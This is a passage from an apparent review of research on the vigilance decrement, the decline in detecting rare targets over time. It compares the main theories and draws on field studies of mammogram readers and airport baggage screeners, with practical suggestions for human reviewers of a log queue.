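A more basic problem is that blood flow follows brain activity. If people gradually stop attending, their brains work less and blood flow slows, so boredom would produce the same decline as depletion. Comparing them with the idle viewers doesn't show which explanation is right, because the idle viewers had no task-related activity to lose.

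In a shorter experiment, Helton and colleagues (2007) had people pick out the letter O from a rapid series of Os, Ds and backward Ds for 12 minutes. Detection declined, but blood flow and blood oxygen held steady. Warm and his co-authors think blood flow may need longer to change. If so, people can start missing targets before the supposed sign of depletion appears, which is a further difficulty for the resource explanation.

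#### Memory load

If working memory is one of the resources that run down, tasks that rely on it should produce a steeper decline. Curley and colleagues cite experiments in which this happened, including a set in which performance fell more when people had to use both spatial and verbal memory than when they used only one.

Other results conflict with this. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* (Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas, 2023) describes an experiment by Desmond and colleagues with pairs of digits. One group looked for a digit smaller than its partner, and another looked for a pair smaller than the previous pair. The decline was steeper in the first group, which did not have to remember anything. Gartenberg and colleagues found no difference once they gave people enough time for the comparison. Hemmerich and colleagues describe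 one study in which memory load had an effect only if it involved the same sense as the watching, and another in which it had no effect even then. The findings on memory load therefore give the theory only weak support.

#### What is the resource?

The theory also risks being circular. It can explain a fall in detection by saying the resource ran out, and steady detection by saying the task was too easy to exhaust it. Unless someone can measure the resource separately, no result could count against the theory. Researchers tried using blood flow in the brain as a separate measure, but it does not distinguish a person who can't keep working from one who has stopped trying.

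A more specific candidate is glycogen, a store of sugar in the cells that support neurons. Neurons could draw on it when they need more energy than the blood supplies, and a long task might use it up. Hemmerich and colleagues discuss this proposal. They note that low blood sugar had no effect on sustained attention in some studies, and suggest that glycogen reserves might have covered the shortfall. That is possible, but no one has yet shown that glycogen runs low in people whose detection is declining.

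Detection can also drop very soon after a task begins and recover after a brief break, as Sharpe and Tyndall (2025) point out in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*. This is surprising if the cause is a slowly draining reserve.

The theory also predicts the wrong kind of error. Fraulini and colleagues describe depletion as lowering sensitivity, but the studies that measured lapses separately mostly found more lapses and a stricter criterion. A defender could reply that depletion causes the lapses, as it does in some recent models, but the theory did not originally predict this.

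### Mindlessness and mind-wandering

According to underload accounts, detection declines because the work is monotonous. The oldest account was that people become sleepy, which doesn't easily explain why they find vigilance tasks so tiring. In 1997 Robertson, Manly and colleagues proposed "mindlessness" as the cause. In their account, when little happens for long periods, people fall into a routine and stop directing effort at the task, even though they are wide awake.

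To study this, Robertson and his colleagues reversed the usual vigilance task. In the Sustained Attention to Response Task (SART), digits appear one at a time and people press a key for every digit except 3. The constant pressing soon becomes automatic, so a person who has stopped paying attention is likely to press for the 3 as well. They found that people who described themselves as absent-minded in daily life made more of these errors.

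The link with absent-mindedness does not hold for ordinary vigilance tasks. Grubb and colleagues (1994) found that absent-minded people detected as many signals as others on a conventional task but rated it as more demanding. They seem to have compensated by trying harder, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they were doing the task mindlessly.

Grier and colleagues tested the idea directly by comparing the 32 inspectors who pressed a key for damaged parts with another 32 who worked as in the SART, pressing for every good part and holding back for damaged ones. If routine pressing makes people mindless, the second group should have found the work less demanding and less stressful, but the two groups' ratings were almost identical. The second group's detection declined less, although they wrongly rejected 15.8 percent of good parts, compared with 3 percent in the first group.

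The smaller decline is weaker evidence than the ratings, because in the SART version someone who misses a part altogether and presses nothing gets credit for rejecting it. A person who did this for a tenth of the parts would "detect" a tenth of the damaged ones without looking. The ratings rule out the idea that people drift through these tasks without effort, but they don't rule out boredom, because forcing oneself to attend to something boring also takes effort.

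#### Where attention goes

In mind-wandering accounts, attention also withdraws from a monotonous task, but it moves to something else, such as dinner or an argument from the day before. Researchers measure this with thought probes, interrupting the task at unpredictable moments to ask what the person was thinking about.

Guidetti and colleagues report that off-task thoughts become more frequent as a session goes on and performance declines. This is hard to reconcile with the depletion account, because daydreaming also uses attention, so people who were running out of it should daydream less over time. *Mind wandering is associated with worsening attentional vigilance*, a study from the University of Miami, found a direct link between increasing mind-wandering and the vigilance decrement. The link doesn't show which comes first, since people who notice they are doing badly may give up and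 think about something else.

People also have some control over when their minds wander. Seli (2018) found that they adjusted their mind wandering in anticipation of changes in the task's demands. This looks more like managing attention than losing it, and it suggests that reviewers may let their minds wander when they expect a run of harmless entries. That is dangerous because a review queue gives no warning before a harmful entry.

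#### Making the task more engaging

If monotony causes the decline, more interesting work should help even when it is harder. Hemmerich and colleagues cite several experiments in which it did. People performed better when researchers made a task more engaging or varied the targets' appearance, even though variation should make targets harder to recognise. In another study, people did worse on an undemanding task than when they had two tasks at once.

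Some results count against boredom as the explanation. In the SART-style experiment in *Vigilance decrement and mind-wandering in sustained attention tasks*, only the demanding version produced a decline. Sharpe and Tyndall add that mindlessness doesn't easily explain a decline on complex tasks that people can't do automatically. But researchers use "demanding" too broadly. A faint target makes a task harder without making it more interesting, while a varied set of targets may make it both harder and more interesting.

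### Accounts in which capacity stays the same

#### Resource control

Thomson, Besner and Smilek tried to reconcile the two sides in 2015, in *A Resource-Control Account of Sustained Attention*. They assumed that a person's total attention stays constant during a task, while the share of it that goes to the task changes.

Guidetti and colleagues set out the argument in six parts. The task and unrelated thoughts draw on the same fixed supply of attention. The mind's natural state is to wander, and attention constantly drifts toward unrelated thoughts. Keeping it on the task requires executive control, the ability to keep a goal in mind and resist distractions. This control weakens with time on task. But if a task needs only part of a person's attention, their mind can wander for a while without affecting performance.

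The last part predicts when detection will start to decline. Suppose a reviewer has 100 units of attention and at first keeps 90 on the queue, but loses one of those each minute as control weakens. If the queue needs 60 units, the reviewer's mind wanders more and more from the start, but they don't miss any more than usual for half an hour. If it needs 80, the decline begins after ten minutes. Detection therefore declines sooner on a harder task, as the depletion theory predicts, and off-task thoughts increase, as the mind-wandering theory predicts.

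The theory's weak point is its account of why control fades. Hemmerich and colleagues interpret the theory to mean that people adopt less effortful strategies because targets are so rare, while Sharpe and Tyndall describe a control mechanism that becomes fatigued. If control tires with use, the theory has moved depletion from attention to the system that directs it, and what runs out is still unexplained.

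In *Relationship of Event-Related Potentials to the Vigilance Decrement*, Haubert, Walsh and colleagues (2018) accept a similar account, in which long tasks deplete the central resources people need to pursue a goal, leading to very short lapses, or "microlapses". They recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 32 people who did the collision task for 40 minutes. Between the first and last ten minutes, d′ fell from 3.88 to 3.22 and the criterion rose from 0.22 to 0.43. Those averages correspond to a drop in the hit rate from about 96 percent to about 88 percent.

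The brain's early response to each display, within the first fifth of a second, grew stronger. The later response to targets, which researchers associate with evaluating and categorising what a person has seen, became weaker and slower, especially in people whose d′ fell most. So the observers still seemed to be seeing the displays, and the problem arose at a later stage. Occasional microlapses could produce this pattern, since a few missing responses would weaken the average, but daydreaming could also produce it.

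#### Opportunity cost

Kurzban, Duckworth, Kable and Myers offered a different explanation in 2013. They proposed that people constantly compare the value of their current task with that of the alternatives they are giving up, mostly without being aware of it. As the task comes to seem less valuable than the alternatives, they give it less attention. *When do we experience effort?* (2026) quotes their view that the feeling of effort is "the conscious, experienced measurement of the costs" of carrying on, especially the opportunities missed.

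Warm and his colleagues take high workload ratings to show that vigilance tasks consume a lot of resources. On the opportunity-cost account, a task can also feel effortful because it is dull and the person would prefer to do something else. Grier and colleagues took away their participants' watches and phones, but the participants could still daydream. High ratings are therefore evidence against mindlessness but not for depletion.

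The account also fits the gradual tightening of the criterion. Once reviewers learn that careful reading rarely turns anything up, they may decide to put less effort into it and report only the entries that look worst. Hancock, a psychologist who has long studied vigilance, goes further and argues that the decrement arises because somebody else imposes the watch.

A change of priorities could explain any decline in detection, because nobody can observe how much a person values the alternatives, such as daydreaming. The explanation can be tested only when an experimenter changes the value of the task and predicts the result in advance.

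### Testing the accounts against each other

The accounts make different predictions about what happens when an experimenter changes the load, reward or variety of a task. The table gives the simplest version of each prediction.

| Account | Heavier load | Larger reward | More variety | Off-task thoughts over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resource depletion | Steeper decline | Little lasting benefit | No benefit, or a steeper decline | Fewer |
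| Underload | Flatter decline, if the task becomes less monotonous | Flatter decline, if it keeps people engaged | Flatter decline | More |
| Resource control | Earlier decline, because less attention is spare | Flatter decline, if people exert more control | Flatter decline, if the task holds attention better | More |
| Opportunity cost | Depends on whether the extra work seems worthwhile | Flatter decline while the reward lasts | Flatter decline, if the task becomes more appealing | More |

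Varying the load is the least decisive test. Guidetti and colleagues list even a steeper decline under heavier load as compatible with mindlessness, so finding one would not distinguish mindlessness from resource depletion.

#### Does executive control decline too?

Only the resource-control account requires executive control to weaken alongside detection. Luna and colleagues tested this in *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement*, with data from 589 people who worked for 33 minutes without a break. Participants again judged the direction of an arrow and reported any that was out of place. The surrounding arrows sometimes pointed the opposite way, which makes people slower and less accurate. The size of this interference shows how well they control their attention.

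Interference increased over the session as hits declined. Hits fell more steeply in the third of participants whose control had weakened most than in the third whose control had not weakened. The same difference appeared in a separate dataset of 340 people.

However, the change in control correlated only weakly with the change in hits (−0.14), so one accounts for about 2 percent of the variation in the other. Hits also fell significantly among people whose control had held up or improved, which should not happen if weakening control is the main cause. Measurement error may partly explain the weak correlation, because the estimates of each person's change in control were unreliable. If the estimates of both changes had a reliability of 0.3, for example, a true correlation of −0.47 would show up as −0.14. Even so, the result falls well short of supporting the theory.

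Satterfield, Harwood and colleagues (2019), in *Does Depleting Self-Control Result in Poorer Vigilance Performance?*, tried to deplete some people's self-control before a vigilance task, but those people's performance declined no more than anyone else's. This counts against a version of resource-control theory in which control is used up. It has less bearing on a version in which people relax control because targets are rare.

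#### Is there an ideal amount of work?

If too much load exhausts people and too little bores them, detection might hold up best at intermediate load. Hemmerich and colleagues describe an experiment from their own group in which detection declined markedly under low and high load but not under intermediate load. They also report that some studies, including another of their own, did not replicate the effect.

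The idea can explain almost any result. If performance gets worse when a task becomes harder, people can be said to have been near the overloaded end, and if it improves, near the bored end. To make a prediction, researchers would have to say beforehand where the middle lies, and the failed replication suggests that they can't yet do so even with a familiar task.

Rann and Almor (2025), in *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, looked for signs of several causes at once. In two experiments, 123 people followed a moving target in a driving simulator while responding to some signals and ignoring others, for about 12 minutes. Overload should produce a decline mainly when signals come quickly, and underload mainly when they come slowly. If people are trading one task against the other, they should get better at one while getting worse at the other. The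 decline began at different times on different measures, especially at the faster rate, and Rann and Almor concluded that all three explanations had some support. Several causes may well operate together, but this design is poorly suited to choosing between them because it can find support for all of them.

#### Do rewards help?

Rewards provide a sharper test. If people miss targets because their resources have run out, money shouldn't restore detection. Luna and colleagues cite an experiment by Reteig and colleagues in which people's performance partly recovered when they learned of an unexpected cash reward after an hour of work. In an experiment by Esterman and colleagues, the prospect of losing a large sum for an error reduced the decrement.

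So people who are missing targets often have some unused capacity, which favours motivational accounts. But the recovery after an hour was only partial, and Hemmerich and colleagues describe the benefit of rewards as a brief burst. Perhaps the reward soon lost its appeal, or perhaps people were also tired in a way that money couldn't fix. The glycogen proposal allows for the second possibility, because it holds that people draw on an emergency reserve when the stakes justify it. Researchers could test between the two by renewing the reward every few minutes. If detection still fell, fatigue would be the better explanation.

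A change in how people spend their attention fits more of the results, including the stricter criterion and the lapses, than depletion or mindlessness alone. Depletion alone does not explain why off-task thoughts increase or why money helps, and people find the work too hard for mindlessness to be the whole explanation. The reason for the change in attention is less clear, and there may be more than one. *An Integrative Model of Effortful Control* (2019) proposes that energy use, missed opportunities and limits on processing can all contribute in the same person, and that the brain's control systems may also weaken with use.

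### What to change in a reviewer's job

If depletion causes the decline, making each judgment easier should help. Grier and colleagues recommend making targets stand out more, giving feedback and reliable warnings, reducing eyestrain and increasing people's sense of control over the work. For a log reviewer, this could mean highlighting the fields that matter, keeping the policy on screen and slowing the queue. Warnings have to be very reliable to remove the decline, since detection still fell in Hitchcock and colleagues' experiment when the cues were right 80 percent of the time. Automatically flagging suspicious entries may therefore not keep reviewers alert for longer.

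Warm and his co-authors also suggest using blood flow to decide when someone needs relief, or to choose people for the job. In one of their studies, blood flow during a short test, combined with a questionnaire on engagement, had a correlation of 0.36 with later vigilance performance. That accounts for about 13 percent of the variation between people, which is too little to justify turning down an individual.

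If boredom is the main problem, the queue needs more variety. An employer could mix different kinds of entries, rotate reviewers between queues or ask for a short reason with each decision. Experiments with varied and engaging tasks show that Grier and colleagues were too pessimistic when they argued that, if mindlessness were to blame, designers would have little to offer beyond full automation or harsh penalties.

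The resource-control account suggests helping reviewers keep their goal in mind, for instance by occasionally prompting them to state what they are looking for, and leaving them some spare capacity so that mind-wandering does less damage. The opportunity-cost account suggests making each catch more valuable to reviewers. They could learn what happened after they reported a harmful entry, or receive a bonus for the test items they catch. Adding 12 test items to the 600-entry queue would also raise the prevalence of targets from 2 to nearly 4 percent, so careful reviewers would find a target about twice as often.

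Giving reviewers feedback is a sensible place to start, because both depletion theorists and the opportunity-cost account support it. Extra work, such as labelling every entry by topic, should steepen the decline according to the depletion account, but may flatten it according to underload accounts. A team can test this on its own queue by randomly assigning sessions to include labelling or not, then comparing how many seeded test items reviewers catch near the end. It would need about 250 late-session test items in each condition to have a good chance of detecting a difference between hit rates of 75 and 85 percent.

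## Does the decline appear in real inspection work?

Mackworth built his clock because radar operators were missing submarines on real patrols, but most of the evidence since has come from laboratories. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) counted 608 papers in a medical database that dealt with the vigilance decrement. They knew of only four studies that had looked for it in people doing their actual jobs.

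Two of the four studies were about radar. A brief report from 1944 described detections dropping after 30 minutes when operators searched for submarines and after 45 minutes when they searched for aircraft, but it didn't say how many operators took part. In 1995, researchers mixed simulated aircraft into the live data of 16 operators at NORAD, the North American air defence command, and found no decline. The other two covered airport baggage and breast screening, where there is now much more data.

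Accidents and missed threats don't on their own show that attention declines over time, because a driver can overlook a red light in the first minute of a journey. Hemmerich and colleagues introduce the vigilance decrement with examples of this kind, in which lapses of attention caused serious errors on roads and railways, in aviation and at security checks.

### Mammograms in England

In the English breast screening programme, two specialists examine each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays) and decide whether to recall her for further tests. Recalling a woman who has cancer is a hit, and recalling one who doesn't is a false alarm. About 1 in 100 women in the study had cancer.

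Taylor-Phillips and colleagues analysed decisions by 360 readers on the mammograms of 1,069,566 women at 46 centres, over a year that began in 2012. Readers had to examine at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year. The software recorded the time of every decision. The researchers counted a gap of 20 minutes between decisions as a break, and repeated the analysis with thresholds of 10, 60, 180 and 480 minutes. They used only the first reader's decisions, because at most centres the second reader could see what the first had decided. They identified missed cancers from records of women diagnosed after developing symptoms in the following three years.

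The researchers measured time on task by the number of cases read rather than in minutes. The median case took 36 seconds, so 200 cases took most readers about two hours or more.

Over those 200 cases, the recall rate fell from 4.66 to 3.24 percent, and the average reading time fell from 73.7 to 55.1 seconds. The hit rate (sensitivity) did not change significantly. The researchers concluded that readers became more accurate as they went on. In a programme that screens two million women a year, the drop in the recall rate would mean 28,400 fewer women recalled.

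#### Checks for other explanations

The data came from a trial in which, for half the sessions, the two readers worked through the same list of mammograms in opposite orders. Recall rates and reading times fell as the session went on in both orders, so differences between the women early and late in the list can't explain the pattern.

The falls might also have appeared because fast readers with low recall rates worked longer sessions and so read most of the late cases. The researchers therefore looked only at sessions that reached a given length, and found the same falls at every length they tried. They also checked whether readers had put difficult cases aside for later. Their main analysis left out cases read out of order, and including them made no difference.

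#### How much of a decline could the study have missed?

These checks make the falls in recall and reading time convincing. The evidence on missed cancers is much less precise because cancers are rare. In the fitted model, readers detected 7.1 cancers per 1,000 women at the start and 6.4 at the 200th case, a fall of 9 percent, with a confidence interval from a fall of about 20 percent to a rise of about 3 percent. The estimate also depends on how long a pause must be to count as a break. A 10-minute threshold gives a rise of 3 percent, while thresholds of 60, 180 and 480 minutes give falls of about 4, 3 and 2 percent respectively.

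For comparison, Teichner's pooled laboratory curves fell by about 10 percentage points. The English totals suggest that first readers caught about 73 percent of cancers, so a 10-point fall would mean detecting 14 percent fewer. The main analysis can't rule out a fall that large, although the analysis with the 480-minute threshold narrowly does.

The researchers also compared hit rates across four stretches of a session, the first of which covered cases 2 to 30. At about a minute each, those cases take roughly half an hour. Most of the decline in laboratory tasks happens within that time, so averaging over these cases could hide an early drop.

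There is also reason to expect some loss of hits. Among women without cancer, false alarms fell from about 4.0 to 2.6 percent, which corresponds to a rise of 0.19 in the criterion if d′ stays the same. That rise would lower the hit rate from 73 to 66 percent if the bell curves have equal width, or to 69 percent if cancers vary in visibility as much as the prohibited items in Sterchi and colleagues' baggage images. Readers would then detect 5 to 9 percent fewer cancers, a drop well within the study's margin of error. They may therefore have become stricter without becoming better at telling cancers from harmless tissue, an explanation Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also consider.

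If the 9 percent fall is real, readers avoided about 21 false alarms for each additional cancer they missed. That is an improvement only if 21 false alarms do more harm than one missed cancer.

#### After short and long breaks

Readers recalled women most often at the start of a working day. After at least eight hours away, their recall rate started at about 5 percent and fell to 3.5 percent by the 200th case. After breaks of at least 20 minutes, it started at 4.7 percent and fell to 3.2 percent. Reading times followed the same pattern.

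A separate analysis found that readers had a stricter criterion and made fewer false alarms after a break of under an hour than after one of more than 12 hours. A short break seems to bring readers only partway back to how they judged cases at the start of the day. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues therefore recommend letting readers work through as many as 200 cases without interruption if they wish. That advice depends on the hit rate holding steady, which is the least certain of their results.

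### Mammograms in Norway

Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance whether they read short or long batches*, did find a fall in detected cancers. They analysed 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists from 2012 to 2018 and counted a pause of 15 minutes as a break. Norwegian radiologists score each breast from 1 to 5 for suspicion, and the researchers counted any score of 2 or more as a report.

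The table compares the fitted results from England and Norway. The English recall rate includes women who turned out to have cancer, while the Norwegian column contains only false alarms.

| Cases since last break | England: women recalled | England: cancers detected per 1,000 | Norway: false alarms | Norway: cancers detected per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (England) or 10 (Norway) | 4.66% | 7.1 | 5.4% | 4.0 |
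| 20 | 4.24% | 7.0 | 5.3% | 4.0 |
| 40 | 3.99% | 7.0 | 5.1% | 4.0 |
| 100 | 3.69% | 6.8 | 4.6% | 3.8 |
| 200 | 3.24% | 6.4 | 3.9% | 3.6 |

By the 200th case, detected cancers had fallen by 10 percent in Norway, almost the same proportion as in England. Only the Norwegian result was statistically significant, but this reflects a difference in precision and doesn't mean the two studies contradict each other.

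The Norwegian hit rate fell from 88.6 percent at the 10th case to 84.8 at the 200th and 82.4 at the 300th. These figures are too high because the researchers had no data on cancers that appeared between screenings, so they could count a miss only if the other radiologist had caught the cancer.

That gap also makes the decline harder to interpret. Detected cancers fell by 0.4 per 1,000 between the 10th and 200th cases, but recorded misses rose by only 0.09. The rest of the fall could be because fewer women late in the list had cancer, or because both radiologists missed more cancers. The two usually read the cases in the same order, so they would be tired at the same point.

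Some evidence suggests that cancers were more common early in the list. The first three cases after a break contained nearly twice as many detected cancers as cases beyond the 66th, probably because staff had pointed out suspicious images and radiologists read those first. Backmann and colleagues left the first three cases out of their model, but reading suspicious images first may also have affected the fourth or fifth.

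The English trial tested whether two readers would detect more cancers if they went through a batch of mammograms in opposite orders. *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, the trial's protocol, explains that programmes usually group 30 to 50 women into a batch, which both readers go through in the same order. If detection declines within a batch, reversing the order for one reader should mean that at least one of them is relatively fresh for each case. The reversal did not increase the number of cancers detected. This is evidence against a large decline over a few dozen cases, but not much evidence about the 200th case, since the median batch in the trial held only 35 women.

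The evidence is stronger that readers speed up and flag fewer cases as they go on. Norwegian radiologists took a median of 35 seconds over the 10th case and 23 over the 150th, and a smaller Dutch study also found both trends. Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues (2012) reported in *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms* that seven readers at one English centre recalled more women in the first ten cases after an hour's break than in the next ten. Backmann and colleagues estimated that faster reading accounted for only 17 percent of the decline in hits.

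### Test images in airport baggage

Airport screeners almost never see a bomb, so nobody can estimate their hit rate from real ones. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, software that adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. It does this to about 1 to 4 percent of bags, according to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023). These projections are seeded test items that let airports measure the hit rate and give screeners more targets to find.

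The screener gets immediate feedback. Hofer and Schwaninger describe three messages in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*. One appears when the screener catches a projected item and another when they miss one. The third tells them that a bag they reported contains no projection, so it may hold a real threat.

The software records hits and misses on the test images, but it usually can't supply a false alarm rate, because it doesn't know what else is in the bags. Without that rate, researchers can't calculate d′ or the criterion. Buser found that a screener's hit rate becomes reasonably reliable only after about 100 test images. In another study, a third of such images were judged unrealistic, so screeners may catch some by noticing the editing, and their hit rate for real weapons could be lower.

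#### Hit rates when the queue is busy

Meuter and Lacherez (2016) used these records to follow screeners at one airport for up to 30 minutes. They split the sessions at the median pace of 5.4 bags a minute. The hit rate held steady in the slower sessions. In the faster ones, it fell from 94 percent to 92 percent after 20 minutes and 87 percent after 30, according to *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023). The miss rate therefore more than doubled, from 6 to 13 percent.

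This curve gets steeper with time, whereas the typical laboratory curve starts steep and then flattens. But accounts differ on when the decline began. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, puts it at ten minutes. If hits do fall faster after 20 minutes, data from 20-minute sessions would be a misleading guide to longer ones.

Buser and colleagues tested longer screening sessions in a four-month field study at an international airport. They randomly assigned screeners to two groups, both of which worked in a quiet room away from the checkpoint. One group could screen for up to an hour, or stop earlier if they felt tired or unable to concentrate. The other kept to the 20 minutes that European rules allow. The analysis included 22 people from the first group and 19 from the second, all of whom had completed at least eight sessions. Together they inspected 436,512 bags.

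Screeners whose sessions averaged 35 minutes caught 85.5 percent of test images on average, compared with 85.7 percent for those whose sessions averaged 21 minutes. But there were so few screeners that the comparison could easily have missed a difference of four percentage points.

Within the longer sessions, the effect of time depended on how many bags screeners inspected per minute. In the fitted model, a typical screener caught about 87 percent of test images early in a session, whatever the pace. Late in a session, the hit rate was about 81 percent at a fast pace, 85 percent at an average pace and 88 percent at a slow one. ("Early" and "late" mean one standard deviation below and above the average time on task, and "slow" and "fast" mean the same for pace.) The decline at an average pace was not statistically significant. Screeners inspected only 15 percent of bags at a fast pace, so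 the overall loss was small.

A much larger study shows that a small decline can also occur at an ordinary pace. Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments*, analysed 642,035 test images seen by 1,482 screeners at one European airport over two years. The hit rate fell significantly within sessions of up to 25 minutes, and fell faster when screeners had more bags to inspect. By the same early-to-late calculation, the rate fell by only 0.6 percentage points at an average pace and 0.8 at a fast one.

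All of these screeners alternated between the noisy checkpoint and a quiet room. They caught about one percentage point more of the test images in the quiet room, but their hit rate declined at the same speed in both places. Differences between screeners were much larger than the effects of time, pace or location.

These studies measured pace as the number of bags a screener inspected per minute, which depends on the screener as well as the queue. Someone who becomes careless will clear bags more quickly, miss more test images and appear to have a heavier load. Carelessness could therefore explain part of the link between a fast pace and a steeper decline. To separate its effect from that of workload, an airport would have to vary the supply of bags at random.

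### Why inspectors speed up

In a typical vigilance experiment, people respond more slowly as they detect fewer targets, but mammogram readers and baggage screeners tend to speed up. Rubinstein proposed the dynamic-allocation resource theory in 2020 to explain why they speed up. He suggested that people gradually withdraw effort from a task that offers little return, and that in inspection work they do this by spending less time on each item. A shorter search leads to fewer reports, so both hits and false alarms fall.

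Rubinstein's three experiments suggest that how people respond determines whether they speed up or slow down. It didn't matter whether the task involved searching an image, or whether the computer controlled the pace. In Mackworth's clock test, observers responded only to targets and could save effort by doing nothing, but an inspector has to decide on every item and can save effort by clearing it sooner.

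Buser and colleagues argue that their results fit this theory better than its rivals. If boredom caused the decline, hits should have fallen most when there were few bags, but they didn't. If screeners had exhausted their mental resources, they should have slowed down, but they didn't. The second argument is weaker, because a tired person may also hurry to finish.

In the larger airport study, screeners spent less and less time on the test images they missed, but the time they spent on the ones they caught hardly changed. We would expect this if they were giving up the search sooner, because finding a weapon ends the search anyway. Latscha and colleagues favour Rubinstein's theory but say this difference still needs explaining.

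Taylor-Phillips and colleagues use a related account, the multiple-decision model, in which an inspector examines one suspicious area after another, judging each against a criterion, until they reach a threshold for quitting. The longer the inspector works, the stricter the criterion becomes and the sooner they quit. The English readers cut their reading time by a quarter while detecting at most slightly fewer cancers. Experts can sense that something is wrong within a quarter of a second of seeing a mammogram, so they may look at the most important areas first and lose little by stopping early. A log reviewer who has to read to the end of an entry to find the harmful action would not have this advantage.

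An employer can look for this pattern without knowing which entries are harmful, because review software can record decision times and the share of entries reported. If both fall during a session, reviewers are probably searching less or becoming stricter about what they report. The employer still needs seeded test items to find out whether reviewers are missing more harmful entries.

### Does the laboratory create the decrement?

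The subtitle of Hancock's *In Search of Vigilance* (2013) describes the decrement as "iatrogenic", a medical term for harm caused by treatment. Hancock argues that psychologists have misunderstood what they are measuring. He thinks inattention grows because people are made to watch a display they would never choose to watch, not because they lose the capacity to detect targets.

The English results fit this argument fairly well. Those readers had chosen a skilled profession, set their own pace and decided when to rest. A student who watches a pointer for two hours has none of that control, and the student's performance may reflect how people respond to pointless work.

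But many jobs also force people to keep watch. Wartime radar operators couldn't look away whenever they liked, and the 1944 report described a decline on real patrols. Airport screeners have to keep up with the queue, and the designers of automated cars require someone to supervise the car. Declines in such jobs show that the effect occurs outside the laboratory, but they don't refute Hancock, who attributes it to enforced monitoring, whether in the laboratory or at work.

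Some surveillance research is also poor evidence of a decline because it shows that people often overlook rare events, but not that they overlook more of them as a session goes on. *"Inattentional Blindness," Not Incompetence, Could Explain Many Failures To Detect Threats*, from Carnegie Mellon University, describes a simulation of security cameras in which people missed about 45 percent of threats when only two appeared in two hours, and 25 percent when threats were more common.

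### What might protect people at work?

High stakes may help people begin at a higher level without preventing the decline. A student who misses a double jump harms nobody, whereas the radar operators were trying to protect ships from submarines. Their detection still declined. Airport screeners know what a missed bomb could do, and their detection declined slightly too.

Expertise doesn't seem to prevent the decline either. Professional screeners in a laboratory study by Ghylin and colleagues caught fewer targets and made fewer false alarms after the first hour of a four-hour test. In *Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI (FAST MRI)*, a training study, the accuracy of readers from the English breast screening programme tended to worsen in batches of more than 50 scans. These MRI scans contain more images than a mammogram, and the readers were still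 learning to interpret them, so experience with one type of material may not carry over to another.

Test images can't explain the mammography results, because the English readers weren't shown any. Cancers, at about 1 percent of cases, were also no more common than targets in many laboratory tasks where detection falls. At airports, the projected test images may well help screeners, since they make targets more common and provide feedback. The field studies can't show how much they help, because there was no comparable group of screeners who worked without the images.

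The effect of being free to stop is harder to assess. Suppose ten reviewers start with a hit rate of 0.90, and after half an hour five of them have fallen to 0.80. If everyone continues, the average is 0.85. If four of the five who are struggling take a break, the average among those still working is 0.88, and most of the decline disappears from the data because the people who remain are mostly those who are coping that day.

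Taylor-Phillips and colleagues' check on session length deals with part of this problem, because it follows only sessions that reached the same point. They reported it for recall and reading time, but not for detected cancers. It also can't show what would have happened if readers who stopped early had been made to continue. In Buser and colleagues' study, screeners recorded ending 129 of 1,170 sessions by choice. They didn't stop sooner when the pace was fast, which is when their hit rate was declining. On average, they said screening became difficult after 39 minutes and the ideal session would last 32.

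Control over the pace has the best support, despite the problem with how the airport studies measured it. Mammograms and bags, like the altitude readings in Thackray and colleagues' experiment, stay on the screen long enough for an inspector to recover from a brief lapse. At airports, hits did not decline when screeners had more time for each bag. Log reviewers have the same protection if the next entry doesn't appear until they are ready. A daily quota or a growing backlog could remove that protection, even if the software sets no time limit.

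## How much do breaks restore detection?

Norman Mackworth's research aimed to find out how long a radar operator's watch should last. Shalev reports that a half-hour rest between two half-hour watches fully restored detection. Covering one screen continuously on that schedule takes two people.

Other observers watched for two hours while also waiting for instructions by telephone. Waiting for a call lowered their detection overall. After an hour they received the only message, which encouraged them to try harder, and their detection then rose sharply. *The vigilance decrement* treats the call as an interruption, while Shalev credits the encouragement. The experiment can't separate the two effects because the same call supplied both, but it shows that people could recover some of their detection without resting.

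*The vigilance decrement* also describes two experiments from 1958 that tried shorter pauses. Jenkins had people watch for double jumps on a clock like Mackworth's while pressing a button whenever a light flashed. Without interruptions, they detected fewer jumps and responded more slowly to the flashes as time went on. Interrupting them for 30 seconds every five minutes greatly reduced both effects. McCormack measured only response times, which lengthened over a watch of 40 to 50 minutes. An interruption after 40 minutes shortened them, and a longer interruption shortened them more.

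Bergum and Lehr gave some of their National Guard trainees two ten-minute rests outside the booth during 90 minutes of watching. These trainees detected signals at a high, almost constant rate, while the detection rate of those who worked straight through declined. The result was the same with 24 signals an hour and with six. Bergum and Lehr thought that even shorter pauses might work as well.

They had less success with feedback, which had reduced or removed the decline in Mackworth's experiments. Some trainees saw a green light when they caught a signal and a red light when they missed one. Trainees who got feedback on every signal did best, followed by those who got it on half, but the differences were not statistically significant. With 20 trainees in each group and only 12 signals in the hour, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

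### Can a few seconds be enough?

Jenkins's interruptions took up about a tenth of the working time. Ariga and Lleras (2011), in *Brief and rare mental "breaks" keep you focused*, claimed that people need far less break time. They proposed that the decline comes from "goal habituation", in which the mind stops keeping an unchanging goal active, just as people stop noticing the constant feel of their clothes. Briefly dropping the goal and then resuming it should prevent this.

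The University of Illinois' *Brief diversions vastly improve focus, researchers find* describes a test of the idea on 84 people, using a 50-minute task. One group did only the task. Two groups first memorised four digits and had to respond if any of them appeared on the screen, but the digits appeared for only one of these groups, and only twice. A fourth group saw the digits and ignored them. Detection declined in every group except the one that memorised the digits and then saw them during the task.

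Neither memory load nor the display explains the result, because the group that waited in vain for the digits had the same memory load and the group that ignored them saw the same things on the screen. But each group had only about 21 people.

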